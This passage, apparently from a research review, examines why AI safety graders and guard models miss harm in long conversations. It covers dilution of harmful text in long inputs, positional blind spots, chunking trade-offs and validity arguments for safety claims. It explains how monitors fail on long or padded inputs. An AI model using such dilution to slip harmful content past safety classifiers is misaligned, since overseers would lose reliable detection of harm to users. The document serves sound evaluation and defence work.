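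As the text grows, the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of it, and the model has to process a longer input, which it may do badly whatever the input contains. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues repeated the harmful passage until it filled the whole length, as a control. The true positive rate then fell by 18 points, compared with 51 over the same range of lengths with neutral filler. Dilution therefore seems to account for about two-thirds of the 51-point loss.

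The team traced the dilution inside six of the guards. These models give each part of the input a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to one, so every added word takes some weight from the rest. As the input grew from 250 to 32,000 words, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five. The models' scores for "unsafe" relative to "safe" fell with it until, in many cases, the verdict changed. When the team hid the filler from the models, the true positive rate on long texts rose from 48 to 70 per cent. When they instead kept only an equally short piece of random filler, it fell to 24 per cent, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful part remains. Artificially raising attention to the passage in the few components that normally locate it recovered at most 6 points, which supports the explanation but suggests it is incomplete.

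Guards also detected harmful prompts more often at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle, with a gap of 31 points at 16,000 words. If the same holds for transcripts, a single harmful reply halfway through a long conversation would be among the easiest to miss.

Every harmful passage in this experiment was harmful on its own, and the filler didn't change its meaning. This was also true when the team used other kinds of filler. Wikipedia text on the same topic raised the true positive rate by a few points, but with real chatbot conversations the average for six guards still fell from 69 to 27 per cent. The experiment therefore measures how much worse guards get at detecting self-contained harm when the input is long. It doesn't show whether a guard can connect a remark in the tenth turn with a medicine mentioned in the first. When every reply in a conversation does some harm, the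 harm doesn't become more dilute as the conversation grows, so such a conversation resembles the repeated-passage control more than the main test.

Better training may reduce the loss. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) trained a guard on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It reached an F1 score of 0.97 for harmful content inserted into long documents and conversations. This is encouraging, although the team wrote the 282 test items itself. When the guard wrote out its reasoning before answering, its true positive rate on the same items fell from 96 to 78 per cent.

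The best window for one grader may not suit another. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) scored users' messages with a detector that uses a language model's internal signals, and varied how many messages it received at once. With one model, the AUROC fell from 0.81 for single messages to 0.74 for all of them together. With another, all the messages together gave the best result, though only 0.59.

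### Judges that receive full transcripts

General-purpose language models are often larger than guard models, and recent ones agree well with people about whole conversations. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 judge simulated conversations of up to seven turns with AI companions. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.95. The judge decided whether the companion showed one harmful behaviour chosen in advance, which is easier than looking for any kind of harm. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) reports a similar result for spoken conversations, on questions unrelated to harm. Two judge models agreed with the majority of five experts on 89 and 85 per cent of items, while the experts agreed with one another on 77 to 88 per cent.

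Liao and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the reply that made a conversation unsafe. They used the judge's verdicts to find the first offending reply in each unsafe conversation. The conversation ending with that reply became an unsafe example, and the same conversation one turn shorter became a safe one. Models graded the latest reply, given everything before it. Of the 857 test examples, 62 per cent were unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have matched that accuracy.

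| Grader, given the conversation so far | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 49% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, with the team's categories | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained on such examples | 74% |

The three guards did worse than flagging everything, despite having the context. One reason is that their categories don't cover harms such as manipulation or control within a relationship. Giving Llama Guard 3 the team's categories didn't help, but training did, so the whole conversation is of little use to a grader that hasn't been trained to detect the relevant harms.

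Claude Sonnet 5's 72 per cent is more surprising, because Claude Sonnet 5 also produced the labels when it judged whole conversations. The prompts differed, which may explain some of the disagreement. The labels are also debatable when harm builds up, because the conversation doesn't become harmful at one identifiable reply. A judge can be reliable about whether a conversation went wrong but much less reliable about where, as the psychologists in the study by Areias and colleagues also found.

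Graders can differ widely in accuracy even when they all receive the full transcript, so the transcript alone is not enough to make any grader accurate. On the human-written conversations that Mishra and colleagues used, a small version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.70 and Qwen3Guard had 0.997. Qwen3Guard's score may partly reflect differences in style, since the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections.

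### Splitting the transcript

The simplest remedy for dilution is to split a long text into chunks, grade each one separately and flag the text if any chunk is flagged. At 32,000 words, using 256-word chunks raised the average F1 score of the six guards in *LongGuard* from 40 to 78 per cent, but it also raised the false positive rate from about 16 to 45 per cent. The false positive rate was higher with more chunks, as expected from the arithmetic of the any-turn rule. It was 35 per cent with 64 chunks per text and 75 per cent with 512.

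False alarms could be even more common on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a set of guards flagged, so most of their chunks were less likely than usual to cause a false alarm. Kasundra and colleagues used overlapping chunks for a small detector of malicious prompts that accepts only 512 tokens. The detector wrongly flagged 17 per cent of harmless items in public tests, which mostly contain short texts, but 71 per cent in a test made of long records of AI agents at work. The texts also differed in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

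Chunking has a more basic drawback for conversations, because the grader sees only part of the conversation in each chunk. If each chunk is a single exchange, the grader is again a per-utterance classifier, with all the limits described in the formal argument. Larger or overlapping chunks help when the relevant turns are close together. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat between players of online games, used blocks of 50 lines as a compromise between keeping context and keeping the input short. But in the tablets conversation, only the first turn mentions the medicine, so a grader given a block that starts later cannot tell what the user threw away.

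### Graders that keep some of the history

Another approach is to give the grader the whole conversation but have it assess only the last message, as in the adaptation of Llama Guard 3 that *TRACE* (2026) describes. Under its instructions, a message that looks benign on its own is unsafe if the conversation is heading towards harm. Such a rule must allow for replies that try to steer the conversation away from harm, or the grader will penalise good replies. The input is also as long as before, so dilution remains a risk.

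Compressing the history shortens the input but can discard information the grader needs. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, fine-tuned three guards on only the user's messages, written as a list, which cut the average input from about 3,200 tokens to under 180. On a set of harmful conversations, Qwen3Guard's true positive rate rose from 55 to 94 per cent with hyphens before the messages, but fell to 34 per cent with numbers. The other two guards did worse even with the list format that suited each best, falling from 99 to 88 per cent and from 75 to 25 per cent. The choice of list marker has nothing to do with harm, so Qwen3Guard's sensitivity to it is an extreme case of construct-irrelevant variance.

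Kim left out the assistant's replies, reasoning that malicious intent mostly appears in the user's messages. That may be reasonable for a filter that looks for dangerous users, but it makes the method useless for grading a dialogue model. If the user's messages were the same, a conversation in which the model refused would get the same score as one in which it helped.

A written summary of the earlier turns, placed before the latest exchange, could keep information about both speakers. The grader would then receive φ(c) = (summary of u₁ to aₜ₋₁, uₜ, aₜ), and Dutta and Kandala's proposition still applies. If two conversations have the same summary and the same last exchange, the grader must treat them alike. "The user has been making more time for rest" would fit both the patient and the student, while "The user has stopped taking a prescribed antidepressant and is avoiding friends" would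 fit only the patient. The summariser therefore has to identify early which details may matter later. An evaluator could check this by asking one group of experts to judge conversations from the summary and last exchange alone, and another group to judge the same conversations from the full transcript. If these groups disagree more than two groups who both read the full transcript, the summaries omit something important.

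*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) uses numerical summaries instead of written ones. One network encodes each turn separately, and a second scores the conversation from the sequence of codes. This prevents long turns from displacing short ones and keeps the turns in order. However, the system keeps at most 256 tokens of each turn and only the latest 24 turns, so a medicine mentioned at the start of a 30-turn conversation would be lost. It also omits the assistant's final reply, which an evaluator would have to add back, because it is designed to assess the history up to the user's last message.

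### Combining two graders

Some harms are easier to catch from the reply alone and others from the whole conversation, so an evaluator could use both graders and flag a reply if either one does. The invented models Blunt and Gentle show what this might achieve. Both give harmful replies 10 per cent of the time, but Blunt's harm is mostly overt and Gentle's is mostly contextual. As before, the grader that receives only the reply catches 90 per cent of overt harm and 20 per cent of contextual harm. Suppose the grader that receives the whole conversation up to that reply catches 70 per cent of overt harm, because the extra text dilutes it, and 60 per cent of contextual harm. Suppose also that each grader wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies and that their errors are independent.

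| | Reply only | Whole conversation | Either grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt's harmful replies caught | 83% | 69% | 94% |
| Gentle's harmful replies caught | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| Blunt's flagged share | 12.8% | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| Gentle's flagged share | 7.9% | 10.7% | 16.2% |

Showing the grader the whole conversation instead of only the reply makes it worse for Blunt and better for Gentle. An evaluator who tested this change only on models like Blunt would conclude that context makes grading worse. Using both graders catches the most harm for either model but raises nearly twice as many false alarms. The whole-conversation grader gives the fairest comparison between the models because it detects the two kinds of harm about equally well. The shares it flags for the two models differ by 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 for the combination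 and 4.9 for the reply alone. The best setup for finding harmful replies to fix may therefore not be the best for ranking models.

Filling in such a table for actual graders requires the true positive rate for each kind of harm at each window. The method in *LongGuard* can measure this for overt harm. For contextual harm, it would need two passages that are harmful only in combination, such as a first message about prescribed tablets and a last reply that congratulates the user on throwing them away. The evaluator would put increasing amounts of harmless conversation between them, and build a control in which the first message is about old newspapers instead. A grader that uses the context should flag the tablet version and pass the newspaper version at every length.

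## The argument that would have to link a score to a safety claim

Even a grader that flagged the tablet conversations and passed the newspaper ones would produce only scores. Concluding from those scores that a model is safe takes several further inferences, and an evaluator can get one right and the next one wrong. Educational testers face the same problem when schools use exam marks to make decisions about pupils, and they address it with a method called argument-based validation. The measurement theorist Michael Kane set it out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013).

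### Kane's chain of inferences

Under Kane's method, evaluators first state how they interpret the scores and how they plan to use them. They write this out as an argument that includes every inference and assumption leading from the test responses to the conclusion. They then check whether the argument is coherent and complete, and whether its assumptions are plausible. Like Messick, Kane validates interpretations and uses of scores, not the test itself.

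*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, describes four inferences:

- Scoring turns an observation into one or more scores.
- Generalisation treats the scores as a reflection of performance in the test setting.
- Extrapolation treats them as a reflection of performance in the real world.
- Implications are the decisions or actions that follow from the scores.

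In a driving test, for example, the examiner marks how a learner handles one route. The examiner uses those marks to infer how the learner would handle any route the examiner might have chosen, then to predict how the learner will drive alone, at night and in the rain, and finally to decide whether the learner gets a licence. Even if the marks for the route are accurate, the prediction about driving at night can be wrong.

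Such an argument can easily omit an assumption. In an early example, Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noticed that none of them dealt with the total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills offset weakness in others. The share of flagged replies has the same property, since hundreds of good replies can offset a dangerous one.

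Kane holds that more ambitious claims need more support but also tend to be more useful, which explains why people are tempted to make them. A developer who calls the model safe has to defend all four inferences, while one who only reports how many replies a classifier flagged has to defend very little.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

For Messick, validity covers the consequences of using a test as well as the evidence for what its scores mean, but he did not count every bad consequence against a test. Suppose a developer withdraws a companion app because a grader found it harmful, and some lonely users lose a source of comfort. If the grader was right, Messick would call their loss a problem of social policy. If the grader mistook warmth for harm, the loss would come from construct-irrelevant variance and would count against the validity of the scores.

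Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this definition combines two questions that need different evidence: what the scores mean and whether to use them for a given purpose. A biology exam's match with the curriculum is evidence that it measures knowledge of biology, but it doesn't settle whether a school should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail. If the exam makes more pupils stay in school, that is a reason to keep it but not evidence that it measures knowledge of biology. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single overall judgement that Messick's definition asks for.

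Cizek does allow that consequences can, in rare cases, reveal what a test measures. In one experiment, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line set very close to them. The men were slower because they found the position too cramped, so the scores partly depended on arm length. Such cases are probably more common with harm graders, because harm to users is itself a consequence. If users come to harm after conversations in which a grader flagged nothing, that harm is evidence about what the score leaves out.

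Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the broader definition partly on legal grounds. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests disadvantaged Black employees, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. The court required tests to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Shepard argues that courts and the public have since come to take "valid" to mean "adequate for its purpose", so experts who switched to a narrower meaning would mislead them.

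Borsboom and colleagues define validity by what causes the scores, and would exclude how the scores are used. Shepard replies that scores usually have several causes. If practice on similar questions also raises scores on an intelligence test, people who rely on the test need to know how much of a score comes from practice, and Shepard thinks an evaluation of validity should include that information.

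Kane's position is the most practical for evaluators of dialogue models because it separates the interpretation of scores from their use and requires support for both. Whether a bad use of a sound score counts as a lack of "validity" matters little to the people it affects. Under Kane's approach, evaluators can accept an interpretation of the scores and still reject a use of them.

### A safety claim and its assumptions

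In an invented example, a developer claims that "this model is safe for distressed users in long conversations" and plans to release it without special protections for them. The developer ran 500 simulated conversations of 20 exchanges each. A per-utterance classifier received each reply together with the message it answered, and flagged 40 of the 10,000 replies, or 0.4 per cent.

| Inference | What the developer assumes | Evidence that would support it |
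|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The classifier flags replies that harm a distressed user and passes the others | True and false positive rates for this model, measured against clinicians who read whole conversations |
| Generalisation | Other test conversations of this kind would give a similar figure | Repeated runs, other simulated users, and margins of error that allow for similar replies within a conversation |
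| Extrapolation | Real distressed users write and react like the simulated ones, and flags go together with harm to people | Studies with human participants, and real conversations linked to what happened to the users |
| Implications | A rate of 0.4 per cent is low enough for release without special protections | The severity of the harm, a comparison with the alternatives, and monitoring after release |

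### From replies to flags

Context blindness first breaks the argument at scoring, because the claim concerns long conversations and the classifier receives only single exchanges. The size of the effect depends on the classifier's true positive rate. Suppose it flags 0.4 per cent of all replies and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. If it catches 60 per cent of harmful replies, the correction formula gives a true harm rate of 0.5 per cent. If it catches only 5 per cent, because most of the harm depends on context, the formula gives 6.1 per cent.

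Clinicians can supply the missing rate, and one mental-health evaluation comes close to showing how. *VERA-MH* (2026) uses judge models to rate simulated conversations for safety. Practising clinicians rated the same conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.77. Judge models agreed with the clinicians about as well, and with each other at 0.78. These figures come from the project's own validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. It is good evidence for a judge that reads whole conversations, but a developer can't use it to support a classifier that reads one exchange, even in the same field and with the same rubric.

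Agreement also doesn't give the developer the figure it needs most, which is the share of serious cases that the judge misses. In 61 of the 1,350 pairs of ratings (4.5 per cent), the clinician rated the potential for harm as high and the judge rated it lower. In another 53 (3.9 per cent), the judge rated it as high and the clinician did not. Both percentages are shares of all pairs, so neither is an error rate in the usual sense. If clinicians had rated the potential for harm as high in 135 pairs, 61 misses would mean that the judge missed 45 per cent of the serious cases. If they had done so in 675 pairs, the judge would have missed 9 per cent.

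The judge agreed better with clinicians when the simulated user was in imminent danger or disclosed a lot, though these subgroup results are uncertain. Agreement was weaker for users like the one in the tablets conversation, who never mentions being in danger. The clarity of the questions probably mattered too. *VERA-MH* reports that narrowing the rubric's questions and arranging them as a flow chart helped raise agreement. Such changes make a measure more reliable, but dropping or narrowing a question may leave part of the harm unmeasured.

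Easy test cases can make a grader look better than it is. Weilnhammer and colleagues used a judge that almost perfectly separated conversations they had prepared as clearly high or low in risk (median AUROC 0.98), but it agreed only moderately with clinicians on ordinary exchanges. A developer who validated a classifier only on clear-cut conversations would know that it recognises extremes, but most decisions about a reasonably careful model concern the cases in between.

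### From the sample to the test domain

Ten thousand replies sounds like a large sample. If the replies were independent, the margin of error around 0.4 per cent would be 0.12 percentage points either way. But replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other. With n replies per conversation and an average correlation ρ between their flags, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

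1 + (n − 1)ρ.

For 20 replies and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, and the margin widens to 0.32 points. The share of affected conversations is even less certain. The 40 flags could be in 40 conversations, which is 8 per cent of them, or all in two, which is 0.4 per cent. This range matters more than the precision of the share of replies, because the developer's claim is about conversations.

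Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of dependence between turns in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They measured 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body, in simulated five-turn conversations with four chat models. Once a model had shown one of these behaviours, it was more likely to show others in later turns.

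For most of the behaviours, more than half of first appearances came after the first turn. This is a good reason to test later turns, but it doesn't show that the behaviours become more likely as a conversation continues. If a model showed a behaviour with a constant probability of 10 per cent in each of five turns, 76 per cent of first appearances would still come after the first turn.

The choice of simulated users also affects the result. In the conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues generated, concerning behaviour was most pronounced with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and least pronounced with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Mentally healthy users who made the same kinds of request received clearly safer replies. "Distressed users" is too vague a description of the test domain, because a developer could lower the flagged share just by changing the mix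 of users.

Repeating a test with the same users and tools can give stable results. When Weilnhammer and colleagues ran every combination of user and chatbot three times, the reliability was 0.75 for a single run and 0.90 for the average of three. Changing the tools had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour when Anthropic's models played the user and the judge, and 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 played both. The second score is still low, but the developer in the example would want to know whether the flagged share changes as much with the tools.

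Repeated runs would not reveal errors caused by missing context, because the classifier would overlook the same kinds of reply each time. Consistent results therefore support only a claim about the harm rate in exchanges taken out of their conversations.

### From the test to people

The next inference, from test results to what happens to actual users, depends partly on whether simulated users are realistic. Crowdworkers rated the simulated users in Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues' study 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, compared with 3.47 for the chat models in the same dialogues. Clinicians rated the exchanges in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study 4.15 out of 5 for realism. These ratings show that the messages are believable, but not that real patients would write them, disclose as much, or carry on the conversation in the same direction after a bad reply.

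The other part of the argument is whether the score is associated with an effect on people, and Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues went further than most evaluators in testing this. Three judge models labelled each message for human-like behaviours. Separately, 1,101 participants talked to either a highly or a minimally human-like system, and the team used direct questions and indirect measures to assess how human it seemed to them. Participants' perceptions matched the automated results. Because the labels applied to single messages, the study also shows that message-level scores can predict a human response, at least when the behaviour is visible in the message.

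This is the right kind of experiment, but it doesn't measure harm. Seeing a chatbot as human-like may or may not lead someone to trust it too much or grow attached to it. Several of the 14 behaviours, such as using the word "I", are fairly innocuous, as the team acknowledges. Comparing two extreme systems also gives little evidence of whether a small difference in scores between two ordinary models would affect their users.

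Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues argue that evaluators of interaction harms need to measure changes in people's beliefs, feelings, decisions and dependence on the system. Finding manipulative language in a reply, for instance, doesn't establish that it influenced anyone's decision. They propose tracing a causal path from a property of the model through its behaviour to an effect on the user, and choosing measurements for each step. As one way forward, they point to research that combined analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users' emotional well-being.

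For the developer in the example, such a study would compare users' conditions before and after their conversations and check whether those who got worse had received more flagged replies. Context blindness could make the result misleading. If most of the deterioration followed kind replies that encouraged withdrawal, flags would be no more frequent among the users who got worse, and the developer might conclude that the model had not contributed.

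Kempermann and colleagues define user-welfare safety as how safe advice is for individual users when they act on it, given their circumstances and vulnerabilities. Under this definition, a developer also needs to know what condition users were in before a conversation and what they did after it. Even all 20 exchanges may not reveal this.

### From the figure to a release

Deciding whether to release a model requires more than an accurate rate of harm. If the model sent a million replies a day to distressed users, a rate of 0.4 per cent would mean 4,000 flagged replies daily. Whether anyone should accept that depends on what the replies contain and what the users would do without the model. Messick recommended weighing a proposed use of a test against alternatives. The developer could, for example, compare a release based on this score with a limited release in which clinicians review a sample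 of whole conversations.

The decision can also add to the errors in the score. If the developer leaves out protections for long conversations because the figure is low, the users who lose most will be those whose harm the classifier couldn't detect. Messick did count bad consequences of this kind against validity, because they result from construct underrepresentation. The developer might also train later versions to avoid flags, which could turn a model like the invented Blunt into one like Gentle.

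A moderation system can flag messages without acting on them. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages in their son's ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anybody. According to the complaint, 23 of these messages had a confidence score above 90 per cent, and flags rose from two or three a week to more than 20 a week over about four months. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death.

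If these allegations are true, the message-level classifier flagged many of the signs of danger, but the system had no rule for turning an accumulation of flags into a decision. The growing frequency of the flags was informative even though the system scored each message separately. A pooled percentage is a poor summary for this purpose because it would combine one user's rapidly rising count with the conversations of millions of people who were in no danger.

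### What the same figure does support

The developer could defend a much weaker claim with the figure of 0.4 per cent:

"In 500 simulated conversations with distressed users, each 20 exchanges long, this version of the classifier flagged 40 of 10,000 replies, or 0.4 per cent (plus or minus 0.3 points). It received each reply with only the message before it, so the test does not estimate harm that depends on anything earlier in the conversation."

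This requires only that the developer's count, description of the test and margin of error are correct. The developer could add a claim about the model's behaviour if clinicians established that the classifier catches at least 80 per cent of replies that are openly harmful to a distressed user, such as encouragement to self-harm. Dividing the flagged share by 80 per cent would then give an upper limit of 0.5 per cent for such replies, or 0.9 per cent after allowing for the margin of error. The limit holds even if every flag was correct, and false alarms would only lower it.

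This claim is useful because a model that openly encouraged self-harm in one reply out of 20 would be unfit for release, and the test would have revealed it. It rules out one serious failure for one kind of simulated user, and readers can see which failures it doesn't address.

### Objections to asking for a full argument

Even without an accepted criterion for harm, evaluators could gather evidence for the scoring inference by averaging many clinicians' ratings. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, clinicians' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.41 and with the judge model's at 0.49. If the clinicians' errors are independent of each other and of the judge's, dividing 0.49 by the square root of 0.41 gives an estimated correlation of 0.77 between the judge and the average of a very large panel of clinicians. Averaging more clinicians would therefore provide a much better criterion,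 though only for harm that they can recognise in the material they receive.

Messick anticipated cases in which the criterion is unreliable or contaminated, and advised relying more on other evidence. An evaluator may omit any particular kind of evidence if the rest makes a compelling case, but the developer in the example has no other evidence. Lacking a criterion is also no reason to prefer the stronger claim, because judging replies safe requires being able to tell whether they are harmful.

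The objection about cost is more serious. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* observes that a full treatment of consequences, including unintended ones, would require "monumental effort". Kempermann and colleagues left their judge unchecked partly because of cost, since the task needs specialists who would first have to train together to reach acceptable agreement.

Shepard considers the work manageable under Kane's approach because it directs effort to the claims that matter most. For the 0.4 per cent figure, the most doubtful assumption is that unflagged replies are harmless, and a small study could test it. Clinicians could read 60 randomly chosen conversations in which the classifier flagged nothing, which would take one clinician ten hours at ten minutes each. If they found no harmful conversations, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5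 per cent of unflagged conversations were harmful. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require the same result in about 300 conversations. If they found six harmful conversations among the first 60, the developer would have to withdraw the claim and could postpone the expensive studies of real users until the model had improved.

Some of the work also needs to be done only once. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiment with human participants a single time and can repeat the automated part for each new model, which takes 561,600 judge ratings. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues similarly expect that, after experiments have linked a pattern of model behaviour to an effect on people, evaluators can test for the pattern with little effort. This works only while the link holds. Kane notes that interpretations and uses change over time and may then need new evidence. A new generation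 of models that behave differently would be a good reason to repeat the experiment.

A score that takes little effort to produce can be enough for a developer who only wants to compare successive versions of one model. If the classifier's error rates stay the same across versions, the flagged share rises and falls with true harm, even if the developer doesn't know those rates. Constant error rates are most plausible when the versions differ little and the test conversations are the same. They are least plausible after training that targeted safety or tone, because such training can change both the kind of harm and the style of the replies.

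Rises and falls in the score call for different responses. A sudden rise is worth investigating whatever its cause, and reading the flagged replies will usually show whether the model or the classifier is responsible. After a fall, the developer has to read unflagged conversations to find out whether harm has decreased or only become harder to detect.

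## What evaluators should report, and what current rules ask for

Readers can interpret the developer's modest claim about openly harmful replies correctly because it specifies what the classifier received. Without that detail, a flagged share of 0.4 per cent in 500 long conversations would look like evidence about long conversations. Several research groups have proposed lists of what evaluators should disclose, and the European Union has a code of practice on evaluating the most advanced models. An evaluator could follow most of this guidance without mentioning the classifier's input window.

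### Putting the claim next to the evidence

Dutta and Kandala's reporting standard, SCOPE (Safety Claims Over Preserved Evidence), has eight fields. The developer could fill them in like this:

| SCOPE field | Developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The model seldom gives openly harmful replies to simulated distressed users |
| Evaluation horizon | One exchange at a time, from conversations of 20 exchanges |
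| Unit of analysis | The reply |
| Temporal determinants (whether the claim depends on timing, order or accumulation) | None, because the claim covers only open harm |
| Preserved evidence | Each reply and the message before it |
| Unsupported claims | That the model avoids harm that depends on earlier turns, or that real users are safe |
| Outcome linkage | None, because no real users took part |
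| Privacy constraints | None, because a program wrote the users' messages |

The fields are most useful when they conflict. If the developer had kept the original claim that the model is safe for distressed users in long conversations, the fourth entry would have to mention timing and the accumulation of harm, and the fifth would show that the classifier provided no evidence about either. For mental-health systems, Dutta and Kandala list five properties that depend on time: whether harm accumulates, and whether the system keeps a consistent stance, intervenes early enough, recovers from a bad reply, and correctly refers the user to help.

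An evaluator could still fill in the form misleadingly without writing anything false. A developer who had stored all 500 transcripts might enter "complete conversations" under preserved evidence, and "20 exchanges" under horizon because the conversations were that long. Readers need to know what text reached the grader, and the simplest way to show them is to publish the exact input that the script submitted for one reply late in a conversation.

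SCOPE also has no field for the grader's accuracy. The developer could fill in all eight entries honestly and still use a classifier that missed half of the openly harmful replies. Dutta and Kandala present the standard as a limit on how people interpret results, so evaluators would have to report error rates as well.

They also argue that a correct verdict can rest on evidence that explains little. Both the per-turn measure and the temporal measure identified one of the counselling sessions they analysed, about managing asthma, as poor. The per-turn measure did so because the therapist seldom asked questions or reflected the client's words. But after the therapist told the client to remove a dog they had owned for twelve years, the client argued against change four times in a row. A developer trying to repair a model would learn more from that sequence than from the per-turn score.

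### Checklists based on reviews of benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined the property they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review gives harmlessness as an example.

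These counts are approximate, because chance-corrected agreement between two experts reviewing the same article was only 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is weak evidence about developers' own safety tests.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 27 items under eight headings. They recommend that evaluators define the phenomenon, acknowledge the aspects they exclude, and justify their metrics by that definition. These recommendations are sensible, but an evaluator who defined harmfulness as a property of single replies could follow all of them without mentioning the rest of the conversation. Perhaps the checklist includes little about graders because only 17.1 per cent of the reviewed benchmarks used a language-model judge, even in part. Most (81.3 per cent) used exact matching, in which a program compares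 the answer with a key.

In their worked example for the checklist, they consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Using flagged replies to judge whether conversations are safe needs the same scrutiny.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using ideas from safety engineering. One author coded the benchmarks and another checked the coding, and the team describes the counts as indicative:

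| Finding | Benchmarks, of 210 |
|---|---|
| Test only risks that are already well understood | 170 (81%) |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 (79%) |
| Use isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 (68%) |
| Ground their definitions or measures in an established framework or standard | 79 (38%) |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 (34%) |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 (17%) |

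The third row counts benchmarks that use only single-turn tests, which is different from counting benchmarks with context-blind graders. In a single-turn benchmark, a grader that receives the request and the reply has the whole conversation. The test itself is limited, because it cannot contain harm that builds up over several turns. The other 67 benchmarks include some longer interactions, but the count doesn't measure whether their graders received the earlier turns. Replacing single-turn tests with multi-turn ones could therefore improve this statistic without improving the grading.

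The review produced ten recommendations and a 37-item checklist. Benchmark designers should state assumptions such as "single-turn only", include multi-turn tests where risks emerge over a longer interaction, and record the version of the judge, the rubric and the annotation guidelines. The team tried the checklist on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, which fully met seven items, partly met 15 and failed 15. The benchmark's judge agreed well with people (a kappa of 0.86), but this was measured on single-turn interactions, so it does not justify using the same judge on long conversations.

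Yu, Engelmann and colleagues also want evaluators to connect scores with actual use. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6 per cent of requests about violence and extremism, which made up 0.79 per cent of a large sample of real use. Multiplying 0.194 by 0.79 per cent gives 0.15 per cent of all requests, but the paper's table gives about 1.15 per cent. For sexual content, the table gives 0.12 per cent and the formula gives 0.90 per cent. These mistakes reverse the order of the two categories, so readers should recalculate the figures before using them.

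A second example shows how a weighted figure can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. The team tested three companies' models on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers and estimated each model's total potential harm, accounting for how many teenagers use it. For suicide attempts, the estimate for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that for claude-sonnet-5, but the team assumed about 20 times as many conversations for the OpenAI model. Dividing each total by the number of conversations gives 0.34 for gpt-5.6-sol and 0.52 for claude-sonnet-5, so the model with the larger total had the lower estimated harm per conversation. A parent choosing a chatbot needs this rate, though someone planning public-health measures may need the total.

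The judge in that example matched an expert's rating on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items, which is compatible with true agreement from 59 to 88 per cent. Most disagreements arose when the expert inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording. If that pattern holds more widely, a judge's agreement with experts will be lowest for users who only hint at their trouble.

### What public records of evaluations contain

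In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a platform that gathers published results into one standard record. They derived their reporting framework from 52 papers and refined the platform after interviewing 12 people who run evaluations or use the results. Under the framework, evaluators who use a language-model judge should report its model, prompt and configuration, and explain how they checked its reliability. They should also say whether they used a multi-turn strategy to elicit the replies.

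A full judge prompt would usually show whether the judge received the earlier turns. But the platform fills its records automatically from existing sources, and none of the fields it imports is specifically for the judge's input. An evaluator could put that information in a free-text field, but nobody could then easily search for all the results graded without the earlier turns.

The platform covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and gives the broadest available picture of reporting practice. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, most often the maximum reply length or the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers supplied none of these settings, while outside evaluators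 supplied 16.6 per cent on average. These settings affect only how the model writes its replies, so even a complete set would not show how evaluators graded the replies.

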